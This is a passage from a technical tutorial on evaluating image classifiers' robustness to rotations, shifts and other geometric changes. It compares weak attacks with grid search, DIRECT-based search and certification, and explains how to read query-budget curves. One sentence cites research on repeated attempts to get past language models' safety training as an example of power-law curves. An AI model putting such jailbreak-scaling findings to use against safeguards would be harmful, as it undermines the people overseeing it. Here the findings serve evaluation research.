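The rows for random augmentation show the simplest matched evaluation, with one random draw in training and one in testing. The inflation is 32 points on CIFAR-10 and 36 on ImageNet. Testing on one random transformation is equivalent to a worst-of-$k$ test with $k=1$, although nobody would normally present the resulting accuracy as worst-case robustness. Increasing $k$ shrinks the gap only gradually.

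A rough calculation suggests what a worst-of-10 test would have given for the CIFAR-10 network that trained on the worst of ten. The earlier estimate gave an average failure fraction of about 0.03 for the 22% of test images that this network got right untransformed but wrong somewhere on the grid. Ten draws miss such an image about 72% of the time. The expected score is then

$$0.69 + 0.22 \times 0.72 \approx 0.85,$$

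which is 16 points above the grid accuracy. The estimate assumed that images the network gets wrong even without a transformation fail over 80% of the box. At 70% the score would be about 80%, and at 85% it would be about 89%, so the inflation would lie somewhere between 11 and 20 points. The calculation also gives all the images in the 22% the same failure fraction. A spread of large and small fractions with the same average would push the score higher, because the gain from images that ten draws almost never break outweighs the loss from those they break easily.

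### Weak searches still train useful networks

Worst-of-10 and S-PGD can still be useful for training. On ImageNet, changing from random augmentation to worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy by 20 points and accuracy on untransformed images from 65.96% to 76.14%, level with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy rose by 10 points. Yang and colleagues also found gains in grid accuracy, from 58.29% to 71.17% on CIFAR-10, from 82.60% to 90.35% on SVHN and from 28.53% to 38.21% on CIFAR-100. These gains in grid accuracy do not depend on testing with the attack used in training.

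S-PGD missed most of the failures that the grid found when it was used to test models on CIFAR-10, but training with it gave 69.74% accuracy on the grid, close to the 71.17% from worst-of-10. It did better than worst-of-10 when training also penalized changes in the network's output. Yang and colleagues report 77.80% against 75.90% with the ALP penalty, which compares raw outputs. Their best CIFAR-10 figure, 78.93%, came from S-PGD with a penalty that compares predicted probabilities instead. On CIFAR-100, S-PGD with ALP reached 52.58%, where worst-of-10 reached 49.30% and worst-of-20 reached 49.98%. The penalty mattered more than the search, since training on one random transformation per image, with no search, gave 73.50% on CIFAR-10 once a penalty was added, which is better than worst-of-10 without one.

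Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the penalty works. They proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, any network that minimises the worst-case loss must give the same output for every allowed version of an image. Penalising differences between outputs leads to the same solution. The penalty may not need the worst version of each image, because the network can learn from any version that changes its output. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular training run will reach this solution, but the figures above are consistent with it.

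Engstrom and colleagues expected a more reliable search in training to bring further gains. For random draws, later evidence supports this only weakly, since Yang and colleagues gained little by going from ten draws to twenty. It is therefore reasonable to train with the faster search and use the extra computation for testing, as they did.

### A published defence, tested again by two groups

The fast search is not always good enough for training. The evidence comes from a different set of image changes, limited by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness must move to turn one image into another, multiplied by how far it moves. With a limit of 0.005, for example, an attacker can move half a percent of the image's total brightness by one pixel. A small rotation or shift changes this distance only a little, which is part of its appeal. The attacker still controls every pixel,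 rather than just a few parameters. In 2019, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter published a defence trained on a fast approximate attack, and two groups then tested the released networks with better searches.

The weakness lay in the step that returns an image to the allowed set after each gradient step. The 2019 attack approximated this step for speed, and the approximation pulled images too far back. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, checked it on random vectors. Where an exact calculation gives a distance of 0.5 from the starting point, the approximation gave between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on its settings. An attack that uses it never reaches much of the allowed set. They replaced it with an exact calculation, and also built a faster attack, called Frank-Wolfe, that needs no such correction. They then attacked three kinds of network, with a limit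 of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Approximate attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, trained on the approximate attack | 86.5% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, trained on Frank-Wolfe | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 85.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on the approximate attack | 81.5% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank-Wolfe | 81.8% | 56.8% |

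Matched evaluation inflated the 2019 defence's measured robustness by 86 points on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the approximate attack also overstated the ordinary network's robustness by 40 points and the Frank-Wolfe network's by 31, so the 2019 defence's extra inflation probably comes from training against that attack. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network has the largest gap, 82 points, because the approximate attack barely affected any of the three networks. The attack's weakness is enough to explain the inflation there.

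Training on the approximate attack still helped on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 3.4% to 41.2%. On MNIST it lowered that accuracy, from 63.4% to 1.1% at the smaller limit of 0.1. Wu and colleagues thought the defended network had overfitted to its training attack. Training with Frank-Wolfe gave higher accuracy on both datasets. This supports what Engstrom and colleagues expected from better searches, at least where the original search is as poor as this one.

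Frank-Wolfe had a smaller version of the same problem. On the first two CIFAR-10 networks, it agreed with the exact attack to within about a percentage point. On the network trained against Frank-Wolfe, accuracy was 62.6% under Frank-Wolfe and 56.8% under the exact attack. Frank-Wolfe also failed on the 2019 MNIST defence, where accuracy under it rose from 4.8% to 39.6% as the limit grew from 0.1 to 0.5, while accuracy under the exact attack never exceeded 1.1%. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the limit, because a larger limit allows every image that a smaller one does. Wu and colleagues traced the rise to a final step that brings pixel values back into the valid range.

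Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, tested the same 2019 networks with a different improvement to the attack. They took larger steps and used the full gradient instead of only its sign. At one limit, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% under the original attack to 20% under theirs, and the larger steps alone brought it to 55%. On MNIST it fell from 94% to 39%. They scaled the distance differently from Wu and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable, but both found that the original attack had badly overstated the defence. Hu and colleagues also suspected overfitting, and compared it with the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training. At large limits, their own more robust network scored lower than the 2019 one against the old attack, as one would expect if the 2019 network had overfitted to that attack.

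### A runway detector in 2026

These comparisons date from 2017 to 2020 and mostly concern networks that are small by present standards. They show how far a weak test has been wrong, but the gap for a current model could be larger or smaller. A more recent example is the system in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (August 2026), which finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image and calculates the aircraft's position from them. An image counts as a failure when some allowed change of camera roll, or of roll and contrast together, makes the estimated position wrong by more than 1,000 metres.

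The experiment compared a gradient attack, random search and a global search that repeatedly divides the parameter box and focuses on the parts that could still contain the worst case. When both roll and contrast varied, the gradient attack did worse than random search. With 10 degrees of roll and a moderate range of contrast allowed, the gradient attack's median error levelled off at about 500 metres, while the global search passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

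The global search and the gradient attack also gave different estimates of how much roll the system can tolerate, defined as the angle at which fewer than 10% of images survive. The global search reached that point at around 15 degrees within about 2,600 metres of the runway, and at around 30 degrees farther out. In most distance bands, the gradient attack had not reached it at 45 degrees, the largest angle tested, so an engineer relying on that attack would have greatly overestimated the system's tolerance. The sample was 100 images. The detector had not trained against any of these attacks, so the difference reflects the weakness of the gradient attack and not matched training.

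## Building a reference with grid search

Every inflation figure above compares a weak attack with a stronger search, so its accuracy depends on how many failures the stronger search misses. The usual reference search for a box with two or three parameters is a grid. A poorly laid out grid can miss many failures, and even a careful one has an error that the evaluator should measure.

### Laying out the grid

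A grid search tests one implementation of the transformation, so the evaluator first has to decide how the software interpolates between pixels and how it fills the corners that the transformation leaves empty. These choices change the result. Engstrom and colleagues repeated some of their tests on images with a black border wide enough to prevent any cropping. An ordinary ImageNet network trained on the bordered images had a grid accuracy of 15.38%, compared with 31.42% for one trained and tested without the border.

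An axis from $-a$ to $a$ with $m$ equally spaced values, including both ends, has a spacing of $2a/(m-1)$. In the 5 × 5 × 31 grid, the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart (−3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3) and the angles are 2 degrees apart. The grid should include the ends because they are the largest changes in the box, and a random draw almost never lands on them. It should include zero because robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if the network mislabels it untransformed. If an attack skips the untransformed image, the measured robust accuracy can even exceed the network's ordinary accuracy, as it did with the gradient attack on ImageNet. An odd number of values on each axis puts one of them at zero.

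The spacing on different axes can be compared in pixels of movement. On a 32-pixel image, a 2-degree rotation moves a point at the middle of an edge by about 0.6 pixels and a corner by 0.8. The shifts are 1.5 pixels apart, so the grid is coarser in shift than in rotation. Half-pixel spacing would need 13 values on each shift axis, or 13 × 13 × 31 = 5,239 points. On ImageNet, where the box allows shifts of up to 24 pixels in either direction, five values per axis are 12 pixels apart.

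Scanning the shifts and the angles separately takes 25 + 31 settings instead of 775, but it misses failures that occur only when the two are combined. In Engstrom and colleagues' results for the ordinary MNIST network, shifts alone made the network fail on 10.2% of the digits and rotations alone on 29.0%, so separate scans could have found failures on at most 39.2%. The full grid found failures on 74.0%, so at least a third of all the digits failed only when a shift and a rotation were combined.

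### Running it

With the grid fixed, the procedure is short:

1. Run the cheap attack that is under test, and set aside every input it breaks.
2. Evaluate the network on each remaining input at zero and at the corners of the box, then at the other grid points in random order.
3. At the first wrong label, count the input as failed and stop testing it.
4. Divide the number of inputs that never failed by the size of the whole test set.

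Step 1 guarantees that the reference figure is never higher than the weak attack's figure, so the inflation cannot be negative. It also catches some failures that lie between grid points. The 775 points divide the box into 4 × 4 × 30 = 480 cells, and a failure region that fills the inside of one cell, 0.2% of the box, contains no grid point. A long region can be much larger and still contain none. If a network fails on an image whenever the horizontal shift is strictly between 0 and 1.5 pixels, the grid misses the whole failure region, a quarter of the box, while ten random draws would hit it 94% of the time.

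Step 3 saves most of the queries on a weak network but few on a strong one. If an image fails at $m$ of the 775 points, a search in random order needs $776/(m+1)$ queries on average to find a failure. That is about 5 for an image that fails at a fifth of the points and 86 for one that fails at eight points. An image that never fails needs all 775. For the CIFAR-10 network with 69.74% grid accuracy, the images that never fail need 5.4 million queries by themselves, out of 7.75 million for a full run on 10,000 images. Stopping early also discards each image's failure fraction, so an evaluator who wants those fractions should run the whole grid on a few hundred images.

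*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 100,000-point grid took 251 seconds per image for ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, on one RTX 3090 graphics card. At that speed, about 400 queries a second, 7.75 million queries take five and a half hours. Small CIFAR-10 networks run faster, but a grid with ten values on each of six axes has a million points per image. At ResNet-50's speed, that would take 42 minutes per image and more than nine months for 10,000 images.

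### Checking the reference itself

Engstrom and colleagues describe the grid result as the "ground-truth accuracy" of a network, but some of the scattered failures they plotted may be narrower than the grid's spacing. The way to find out how much a grid misses is to run a finer one. Yang and colleagues did this for nine networks trained on the worst of ten random transformations, using ten values for each shift and 75 for the angle, or 7,500 points:

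| Dataset | Network learns from | 775 points | 7,500 points | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Transformed images | 89.75% | 89.29% | 0.46 |
| SVHN | Both | 88.83% | 88.02% | 0.81 |
| SVHN | Both, with ALP | 92.17% | 91.79% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformed images | 70.35% | 68.28% | 2.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 68.14% | 65.69% | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both, with ALP | 75.89% | 74.58% | 1.31 |
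| CIFAR-100 | Transformed images | 38.21% | 36.04% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 35.93% | 33.62% | 2.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both, with ALP | 49.30% | 47.95% | 1.35 |

Yang and colleagues called these reductions minor and kept the coarse grid for their other experiments. The reductions probably understate what the coarse grid missed, because the finer grid does not contain the coarse one. Ten equally spaced shifts from −3 to 3 share only the two end values with the five coarse shifts. If both grids are evenly spaced from edge to edge, they share only 12 points. Some images may therefore be misclassified somewhere on the coarse grid but nowhere on the fine one, and counting failures from both grids would lower the accuracy further.

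A better refinement keeps every old point and adds one halfway between each pair of neighbours. Five values become nine and 31 become 61, which gives 9 × 9 × 61 = 4,941 points. This grid is smaller than the 7,500-point one, and accuracy on it cannot be higher than on the 775-point grid, because it includes all of those points. Only images that passed the coarse grid need the finer test, and a random thousand of them is usually enough. If 20 of the thousand fail and the coarse grid accuracy was 70%, the finer grid would lower it by about 1.4 percentage points. If that drop is too large for the purpose, the grid needs another refinement.

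Whether an error of one or two points matters depends on what the reference is used for. The 20-point gap between S-PGD and the grid on CIFAR-10 would remain on a finer grid, which can only lower the reference and widen the gap. Comparing two networks is harder, because refinement lowers their scores by different amounts. On CIFAR-10, the drops in the table range from 1.31 to 2.45 points, so a lead of less than about a point on the coarse grid might vanish on the finer one. Yang and colleagues' gain of 0.18 points from training one of their methods on twenty draws instead of ten is far smaller than that.

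### Boxes too large for a grid

A grid samples the parts of the box where the network is confident as densely as the parts where it nearly fails. Adaptive searches use earlier results to decide where to look next. One of the best known is DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", which dates from 1993. *The DIRECT algorithm* (Jones and Martins, 2020) reviews how it works and where it performs poorly.

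DIRECT looks for the lowest value of a function, and for robustness a suitable function is the margin: the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label,

$$\ell(\theta) = f_w(T(x;\theta))_y - \max_{k \neq y} f_w(T(x;\theta))_k.$$

A negative margin means a wrong label, so searching for the lowest margin finds a misclassification that keeping the highest-loss setting could miss.

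The search evaluates the centre of the box, cuts the box into thirds, and evaluates the centres of the new pieces. It then cuts the most promising pieces into thirds and repeats this until it has used its budget. Suppose the only parameter is an angle between −30 and 30 degrees. The first three centres are −20, 0 and 20 degrees, with margins of, say, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. All the pieces are the same size, so DIRECT cuts the one with the lowest margin, which runs from 10 to 30 degrees. It evaluates two new centres, at 13.3 and 26.7 degrees, and finds margins of 0.35 and 0.1.

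The next candidates for cutting are a short piece with a low margin and a long piece that is still mostly unexplored. If the margin changes by at most $K$ per degree, then on a piece with centre $c$ and half-length $d$ it cannot fall below $\ell(c) - Kd$. This bound is $0.1 - 3.3K$ for the short piece around 26.7 degrees and $0.5 - 10K$ for the long piece around −20 degrees. The short piece has the lower bound when $K$ is below 0.06, and the long piece when $K$ is above it. DIRECT does not need a value for $K$, because it cuts every piece that has the lowest bound for some $K$, provided that cutting it could improve noticeably on the best result so far. Here it cuts both pieces, so it refines the best result and samples the less explored piece in the same round. It uses no gradients, random seeds or restarts.

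Wang and colleagues adapted DIRECT to image classifiers in a tool called GeoRobust. A graphics card evaluates a batch of images almost as quickly as a single one, so GeoRobust cuts more pieces in each round than DIRECT. It also stops cutting pieces that reach a minimum size. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with four parameters: rotation of up to 20 degrees, horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 22.4 pixels each, and scaling by up to 10%.

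| Search | Queries per image | Seconds per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRobust | about 1,295 | 4.5 | 46% |
| Random draws | 8,000 | 19.1 | 49% |
| Grid | 100,000 | 251.3 | 46% |

GeoRobust matched the grid with about 1/77 as many queries. The match is less exact than it looks, because Wang and colleagues count an image as robust under GeoRobust only if an estimated lower bound on its margin stays above zero. To estimate this bound, they take the lowest margin found and subtract the most it could fall within the piece of the search space around that point, assuming the steepest slope between any two neighbouring points sampled so far. An image can therefore count against the network even if the search found no failure on it.

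Wang and colleagues label the resulting figures "verified", but the estimate is not a proof, because the sample can miss the steepest slope in the box and a lower margin may lie in a different piece. In their test of 18 ImageNet classifiers, the estimated scores differ widely from the scores based on failures that GeoRobust found. One ResNet-50 scored 54.0% when only found failures counted against it, and 31.1% by the estimate. The count of found failures is a safer reference because anyone can rerun each failing setting and see the wrong label.

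GeoRobust shares DIRECT's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds on $n$ parameters, the lowest margin found is within $K(T+1)^{-1/n}$ of the true minimum, where $K$ is now the steepest slope after rescaling each parameter to a unit range. Halving this bound takes about 8 times as many rounds with three parameters and 64 times as many with six. Jones and Martins consider DIRECT useful for up to about six variables. In one of their examples, adding a third variable that had no effect on the function raised the number of evaluations needed to get within 1% of the minimum from 51 to 839. DIRECT also evaluates only the centres of pieces, so it never tests the edges of the box exactly and can be slow when the worst case lies there. As with a grid, an evaluator should add the corners and the transformations found by the weak attack to DIRECT's results.

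### What a search without finds can support

GeoRobust is the global search that beat the gradient attack on the runway detector. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe ran it on 100 images, changing camera roll alone and then roll and contrast together. With roll alone, GeoRobust left the smallest share of images within the 1,000-metre error limit at every range they tried, from 2 to 30 degrees either way. With 30 degrees of roll and contrast between 0.4 and 2.5 times normal, almost no images stayed within the limit.

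Gradients cannot pass through the usual program that turns runway corners into a position, so Theau and Ducoffe gave the gradient attack a differentiable replacement. On 1,000 unattacked images, the median position error was 238 metres with the replacement and 201 metres with the usual program. The replacement made larger errors on some images, but the similar medians suggest that it was not the main reason the attack failed.

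In most of the study's four distance bands, at least 10% of images survived the gradient attack up to the test's 45-degree limit. The paper calls such a result a "guaranteed robustness zone", but it was not a guarantee, because GeoRobust found the failures at smaller angles.

The criterion would be weak even with a perfect search. Splitting 100 images into four equal bands puts 25 in each. A band could then count as robust up to 45 degrees even if 22 of its images had failed at smaller angles, because the three that survived are 12% of the band, which is above the 10% threshold.

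GeoRobust could not have supplied a guarantee either if it had found nothing. Jones and Martins point out that if a deterministic search leaves some interval unsampled, the function can be changed only inside that interval by adding a deep, narrow dip. The search then gets the same values, takes the same steps and returns the same answer, which is now wrong. Only a limit on how fast the function can change rules out such a dip. Theau and Ducoffe show that such a limit exists under certain conditions, one of which is that the detector keeps choosing the same candidate runway throughout the box. They do not calculate the limit, and the conditions can break down where the system fails. For example, the study assigns an error of 5,000 metres when the detector misses the runway altogether, so the error can jump from one angle to the next.

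The paper also reports that GeoRobust rules out over 80% of the search area within ten rounds, but that 80% is only the area of the pieces not chosen for cutting in that round, and DIRECT can return to them later. In one of Jones and Martins' test problems, DIRECT spent 255 of its first 415 evaluations around a minimum that was not the lowest. The true minimum lay in a larger piece that it had not chosen because the function happened to be high at that piece's centre. The worst case may therefore still lie in the 80%. The failures that GeoRobust did find are real, since each one is an angle and a contrast at which the position error exceeds 1,000 metres.

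### Certificates as the lower bound

A certificate proves that a model is robust on a given image, which a grid search cannot do. The share of test images with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and the grid accuracy is an upper bound.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method of certifying an image. It computes limits on the value each pixel can take as the parameters vary, and these limits enclose every image the transformation can produce. A second program then calculates the lowest margin the network could have anywhere inside the enclosure. The image is certified if that margin is positive, but a negative margin may leave the question open, because the enclosure also contains images that no rotation or shift produces.

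The enclosure gets looser as the range widens, because a pixel's value can rise and fall several times during a large rotation and simple bounds fit it poorly. Batten and colleagues tightened the bounds by using two straight segments on each side, where earlier work used one. On a small convolutional network for MNIST with rotations of up to 10 degrees, this raised the certified share of 50 digits from 20% to 48%. About half of the digits remained undecided, even with up to 30 minutes of computing for each.

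The counterexamples from such a program also need checking. For a two-layer network under shearing, the program found supposed counterexamples for 80% of the digits with the looser limits and certified 26% with the tighter ones. These add up to more than 100%, so some of the counterexamples must have been images that no shear produces. The upper end of the bracket should therefore come from a grid search, which tests only real transformations.

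Splitting the range into short intervals and certifying each one keeps the enclosures tight. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) certified 98.0% of MNIST test digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, in steps of 1 degree. It took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for an older tool. But each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces, as it does the number of grid points.

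Larger networks and more complicated transformations remain difficult to certify. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested networks against small three-dimensional camera movements. For camera rolls of up to 5 degrees, it certified 61% of cases on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10. On a set of German traffic-sign photographs, it certified no cases for any of the six movements tested, and 178 attempts timed out. The paper takes this as further evidence that the traffic-sign networks lack robustness, but a timeout doesn't show whether a network is robust. A grid search over the roll angle alone would have shown how many of those images the networks get wrong.

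## Drawing and reading restart and query-budget curves

A grid search takes too long with more than a few parameters, but an evaluator can always run the weak attack for longer and see whether the measured robust accuracy keeps falling. A budget curve plots that accuracy against the number of queries or restarts per input. The curve is easy to draw, but it can look almost flat while the attack is still missing most of the failures.

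### Drawing the curve

One long run of the attack is enough to draw the whole query-budget curve. For each test input, the evaluator records the first query at which the model gives a wrong label, counting the untransformed input as query 0, or records that the model never fails. The accuracy at a budget of $k$ is the share of inputs that have not failed by query $k$, so an input that first fails at query 37 counts as correct at budgets up to 36 and as a failure from 37 onwards. Because every budget uses the same run, accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows.

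A logarithmic axis suits the budget because each doubling takes the same width. On a linear axis that ends at 1,000 queries, the first 100 take up only a tenth of the width, and a long, slow decline after them looks flat.

The axis should count every pass through the network. Worst-of-$k$ uses $k$ queries, but each step of a gradient attack needs a query and then a backward pass, which takes about as much compute as the query. A five-step S-PGD run therefore takes about eleven passes, two for each step and one to check the label where the run stops. Ten restarts take about 110 passes. If the axis counts only restarts, an attack with 200 steps appears to use no more compute than one with five. Evolutionary searches also differ in how many queries they use per update. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, one such search uses a single query and another uses six.

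The best settings for a gradient attack, such as its step size, can change with the query budget. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, choose the best setting separately for each point on their curves. This is a fair way to compare attacks, but they tried up to 96 settings for one attack, and the axis leaves out the queries used to try them. An evaluator who wants to measure the network's robustness should keep every failure found while tuning and count the tuning queries too.

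The run should go far past the training budget, because a test with 20 draws adds little for a network trained on the worst of ten draws. A thousand draws, 100 times the training budget, is a reasonable minimum. On 1,000 test images, that is at most a million queries, or about 40 minutes at the speed Wang and colleagues measured for ResNet-50.

The last step is to repeat the run with several random seeds and show the spread as error bars. The final figure should pool the draws from all the seeds. Networks trained with different seeds can differ far more than attacks do. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* reports one training method for which two of three networks scored 71.41% under worst-of-10, and the third brought the average down to 54.03%.

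An evaluator who keeps drawing after the first failure can get a smoother curve from the same run. The method comes from work on language models that attempt a problem many times, where researchers estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the standard estimator. For an image that fails on $s$ of $n$ random draws, the estimated chance of passing $k$ draws is

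$$\binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ logged draws that contain no failure. With 3 failures in 100 draws, the estimate for worst-of-10 is 72.7%. Its average over repeated runs equals the true chance, but it exists only for $k$ up to $n$. Beyond that, the evaluator needs either more draws or a model.

Kazdan and colleagues also suggest giving most of the draws to the hardest problems, which here are the images that have not failed yet, because whether an image fails at 25% or 75% of the settings hardly affects the curve at large budgets. On synthetic data, this allocation did much better than dividing the draws equally when a few problems were far harder than the rest, and they found no case where it did clearly worse.

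### A curve that steepens before it levels off

The test set from the second worked example has 700 images with $p=0$, 200 with $p=0.01$ and 100 with $p=0.2$. Its expected accuracy under worst-of-$k$ is

$$A_k = 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.99^k + 0.1 \times 0.8^k,$$

and the true robust accuracy is 70%.

| Draws per image | Measured accuracy | Lost since the previous row | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.2% | | 19.2 points |
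| 20 | 86.5% | 2.7 points | 16.5 points |
| 40 | 83.4% | 3.1 points | 13.4 points |
| 80 | 79.0% | 4.4 points | 9.0 points |
| 160 | 74.0% | 5.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 320 | 70.8% | 3.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 640 | 70.0% | 0.8 points | 0.0 points |

The accuracy lost per doubling grows until 160 draws and then shrinks. Each group of images causes its own drop in the curve. If each draw breaks an image in the group with probability $p$, a share $x=(1-p)^k$ of the group survives $k$ draws and $x^2$ survives $2k$, so the doubling breaks $x-x^2$ of the group. This share is largest, at a quarter, when half the group has survived, after about $0.7/p$ draws. The largest drop from one doubling therefore comes between 3 and 6 draws for the images with $p=0.2$, and between 69 and 138 for those with $p=0.01$.

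The curve briefly levels off between the two steps, with accuracy falling by 3.1 points from 5 to 10 draws and by 2.7 points from 10 to 20. An evaluator who stopped there would see the curve flattening and might report 86.5% for a network whose true accuracy is 70%. The training budget often lies close to such a stretch, because training has removed the larger failure regions and left the smaller ones.

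Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against its iterations and checking that doubling the iterations changes little. The check is sound if the budget is already large compared with $1/p$ for the remaining failures, where $p$ is the chance that a single draw finds the failure, but nobody knows $p$ in advance. If a tenth of the images had $p=0.0001$, doubling from 100 to 200 draws would lower accuracy by 0.1 points, and the largest drop from any doubling would come between about 7,000 and 14,000 draws.

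Random variation makes the early part of the curve even harder to read. In the example, the attack breaks 27 more images on average between 10 and 20 draws, and 31 more between 20 and 40. Each count varies by about five images from seed to seed, so in three runs out of ten the loss per doubling would appear to shrink, although on average it grows. Averaging over ten seeds would give the correct direction about 19 times in 20.

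*Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Oriol Barbany's student project on MNIST digits, shows how steeply a measured curve can fall just past the training budget. Its parameter box added shear of up to 20 degrees and scaling of each axis between 0.6 and 1.4 times to the usual shifts and rotations, for six parameters in total. Networks trained on the worst of ten draws scored 97.05% on untransformed digits, 75.91% under worst-of-10, and 39.58% under worst-of-100. The worst-of-10 test overstated their robustness by at least 36 points, and perhaps by much more, since Barbany ran no grid search on this box and stopped at 100 draws.

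Very different networks can produce the same two points on a curve. If 39% of the digits never fail and the others each fail at 5% of the settings, accuracy is about 76% under worst-of-10 and about 40% under worst-of-100, close to the published figures, and the curve is flat from there on. The same two points also fit a curve that keeps falling, as in the next calculation.

### The power-law tail and what extrapolation assumes

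Suppose that the failure fractions of the test images, instead of falling into a few groups, follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with density

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}, \qquad B(a,b)=\frac{\Gamma(a)\,\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma(a+b)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. When $a$ is small, many images have tiny failure fractions. The expected accuracy under worst-of-$k$ is

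$$A_k = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp = \frac{B(a,\,b+k)}{B(a,b)} = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(a+b+k)}.$$

For large $k$, the last ratio approaches $k^{-a}$, so

$$A_k \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a}.$$

This is a power law, so the curve is a straight line with slope $-a$ when both axes are logarithmic. Each doubling of the budget multiplies the accuracy by $2^{-a}$. With $a=0.1$, every doubling removes about 7% of the remaining accuracy.

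Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* to explain how language models' failure rates fall over repeated attempts at a set of mathematics problems. The chance that a model has not yet solved a given problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over all the problems falls only as a power law, because a few problems have a very small chance of success on each attempt. Likewise, the images that survive $k$ draws are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$, and under a Beta distribution the share of images that survive shrinks in proportion to $k^{-a}$.

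They also proved that only the density near $p=0$ matters. Any density that behaves like $p^{a-1}$ there gives a tail proportional to $k^{-a}$, and under mild conditions the converse holds. If no failure fraction lies between zero and some minimum, the curve approaches its limit exponentially, as in the worked example. The researchers saw this difference in repeated attempts to get past the safety training of language models. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the attempts succeeded on every prompt within the budget, and the curve fell faster than any power law.

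Extrapolating the line to larger budgets assumes that the pattern continues for failure fractions too small to have shown up yet. It also assumes that draws are independent and each have the same chance of failure, which is true of worst-of-$k$ but not of a search that learns from earlier queries.

A further assumption does the most damage in a robustness test. A Beta distribution puts no images at exactly $p=0$, so the extrapolated accuracy always goes to zero in the end, whatever the network. This may be reasonable for a language model, where every answer has some small probability. In a parameter box, however, the share of images with $p=0$ is the robust accuracy itself, and the method assumes that it is nil. The evaluator could add a fixed share of robust images to the model and estimate that share along with $a$ and $b$. But the data may say very little about it, as two invented networks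 show:

| Draws per image | Network A: every image can fail | Network B: 30% of images never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| 30 | 67.6% | 67.3% |
| 100 | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 1,000 | 47.7% | 49.9% |
| 10,000 | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% |

For network A, the failure fractions follow a Beta distribution with $a=0.1$ and $b=1$. For network B, the failure fractions of the images that can fail follow a Beta distribution with $a=0.18$ and $b=1.3$. The two curves differ by at most 0.3 points up to 100 draws, which a test on 1,000 images could not detect, yet the true robust accuracies are 30 points apart.

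The same ambiguity affects Barbany's six-parameter result. A power law through the two published points has $a=0.28$ and predicts about 21% at 1,000 draws and 11% at 10,000. If instead 39% of the digits never fail, the figure would be 39% at both. Running 1,000 draws on a small digit classifier would take little compute and would distinguish the two cases, so there is little reason to extrapolate.

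When a longer run isn't feasible, Kazdan and colleagues advise against the usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms. The points on a curve come from the same draws, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. At small budgets, a term that soon dies out can also determine the slope. Instead, they fit the Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem. With a total of 10,000 attempts across all problems, this predicted the success rate at large $k$ more accurately than the straight line did, measured against a reference of 10,000 attempts per problem.

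Even a good fit can underestimate the worst case. Roy and colleagues fitted a tail distribution to the errors of randomly drawn hardware settings. On two of their four tasks, the fitted tail ended below an error their search had already found.

### Restarts and false plateaus

The formula for $A_k$ gives a curve for restarts when $p$ is replaced with $q$, the chance that one gradient run finds a failure. The curve levels off at the share of images with $q=0$, which overstates robustness if some of those images do have failures.

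For the same 1,000 images, suppose the gradient attack breaks those with $p=0.2$ in nine runs out of ten. Of the 200 with $p=0.01$, 50 have $q=0.3$, and on the other 150 every run stops at a correctly labelled setting. The measured accuracy is 89.5% after one restart, 85.8% after five, 85.1% after ten and 85.0% after 100. The curve looks like that of a converged attack, but the accuracy it levels off at is 15 points too high.

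The problem becomes visible if the attack also checks the label at each random start and at each setting along the way. Then $q$ is at least as large as $p$, so the 150 images fail at a rate of at least 1% per restart, and the accuracy after 100 restarts drops to about 75%. The added checks need no extra network runs at settings where the attack has already computed a gradient.

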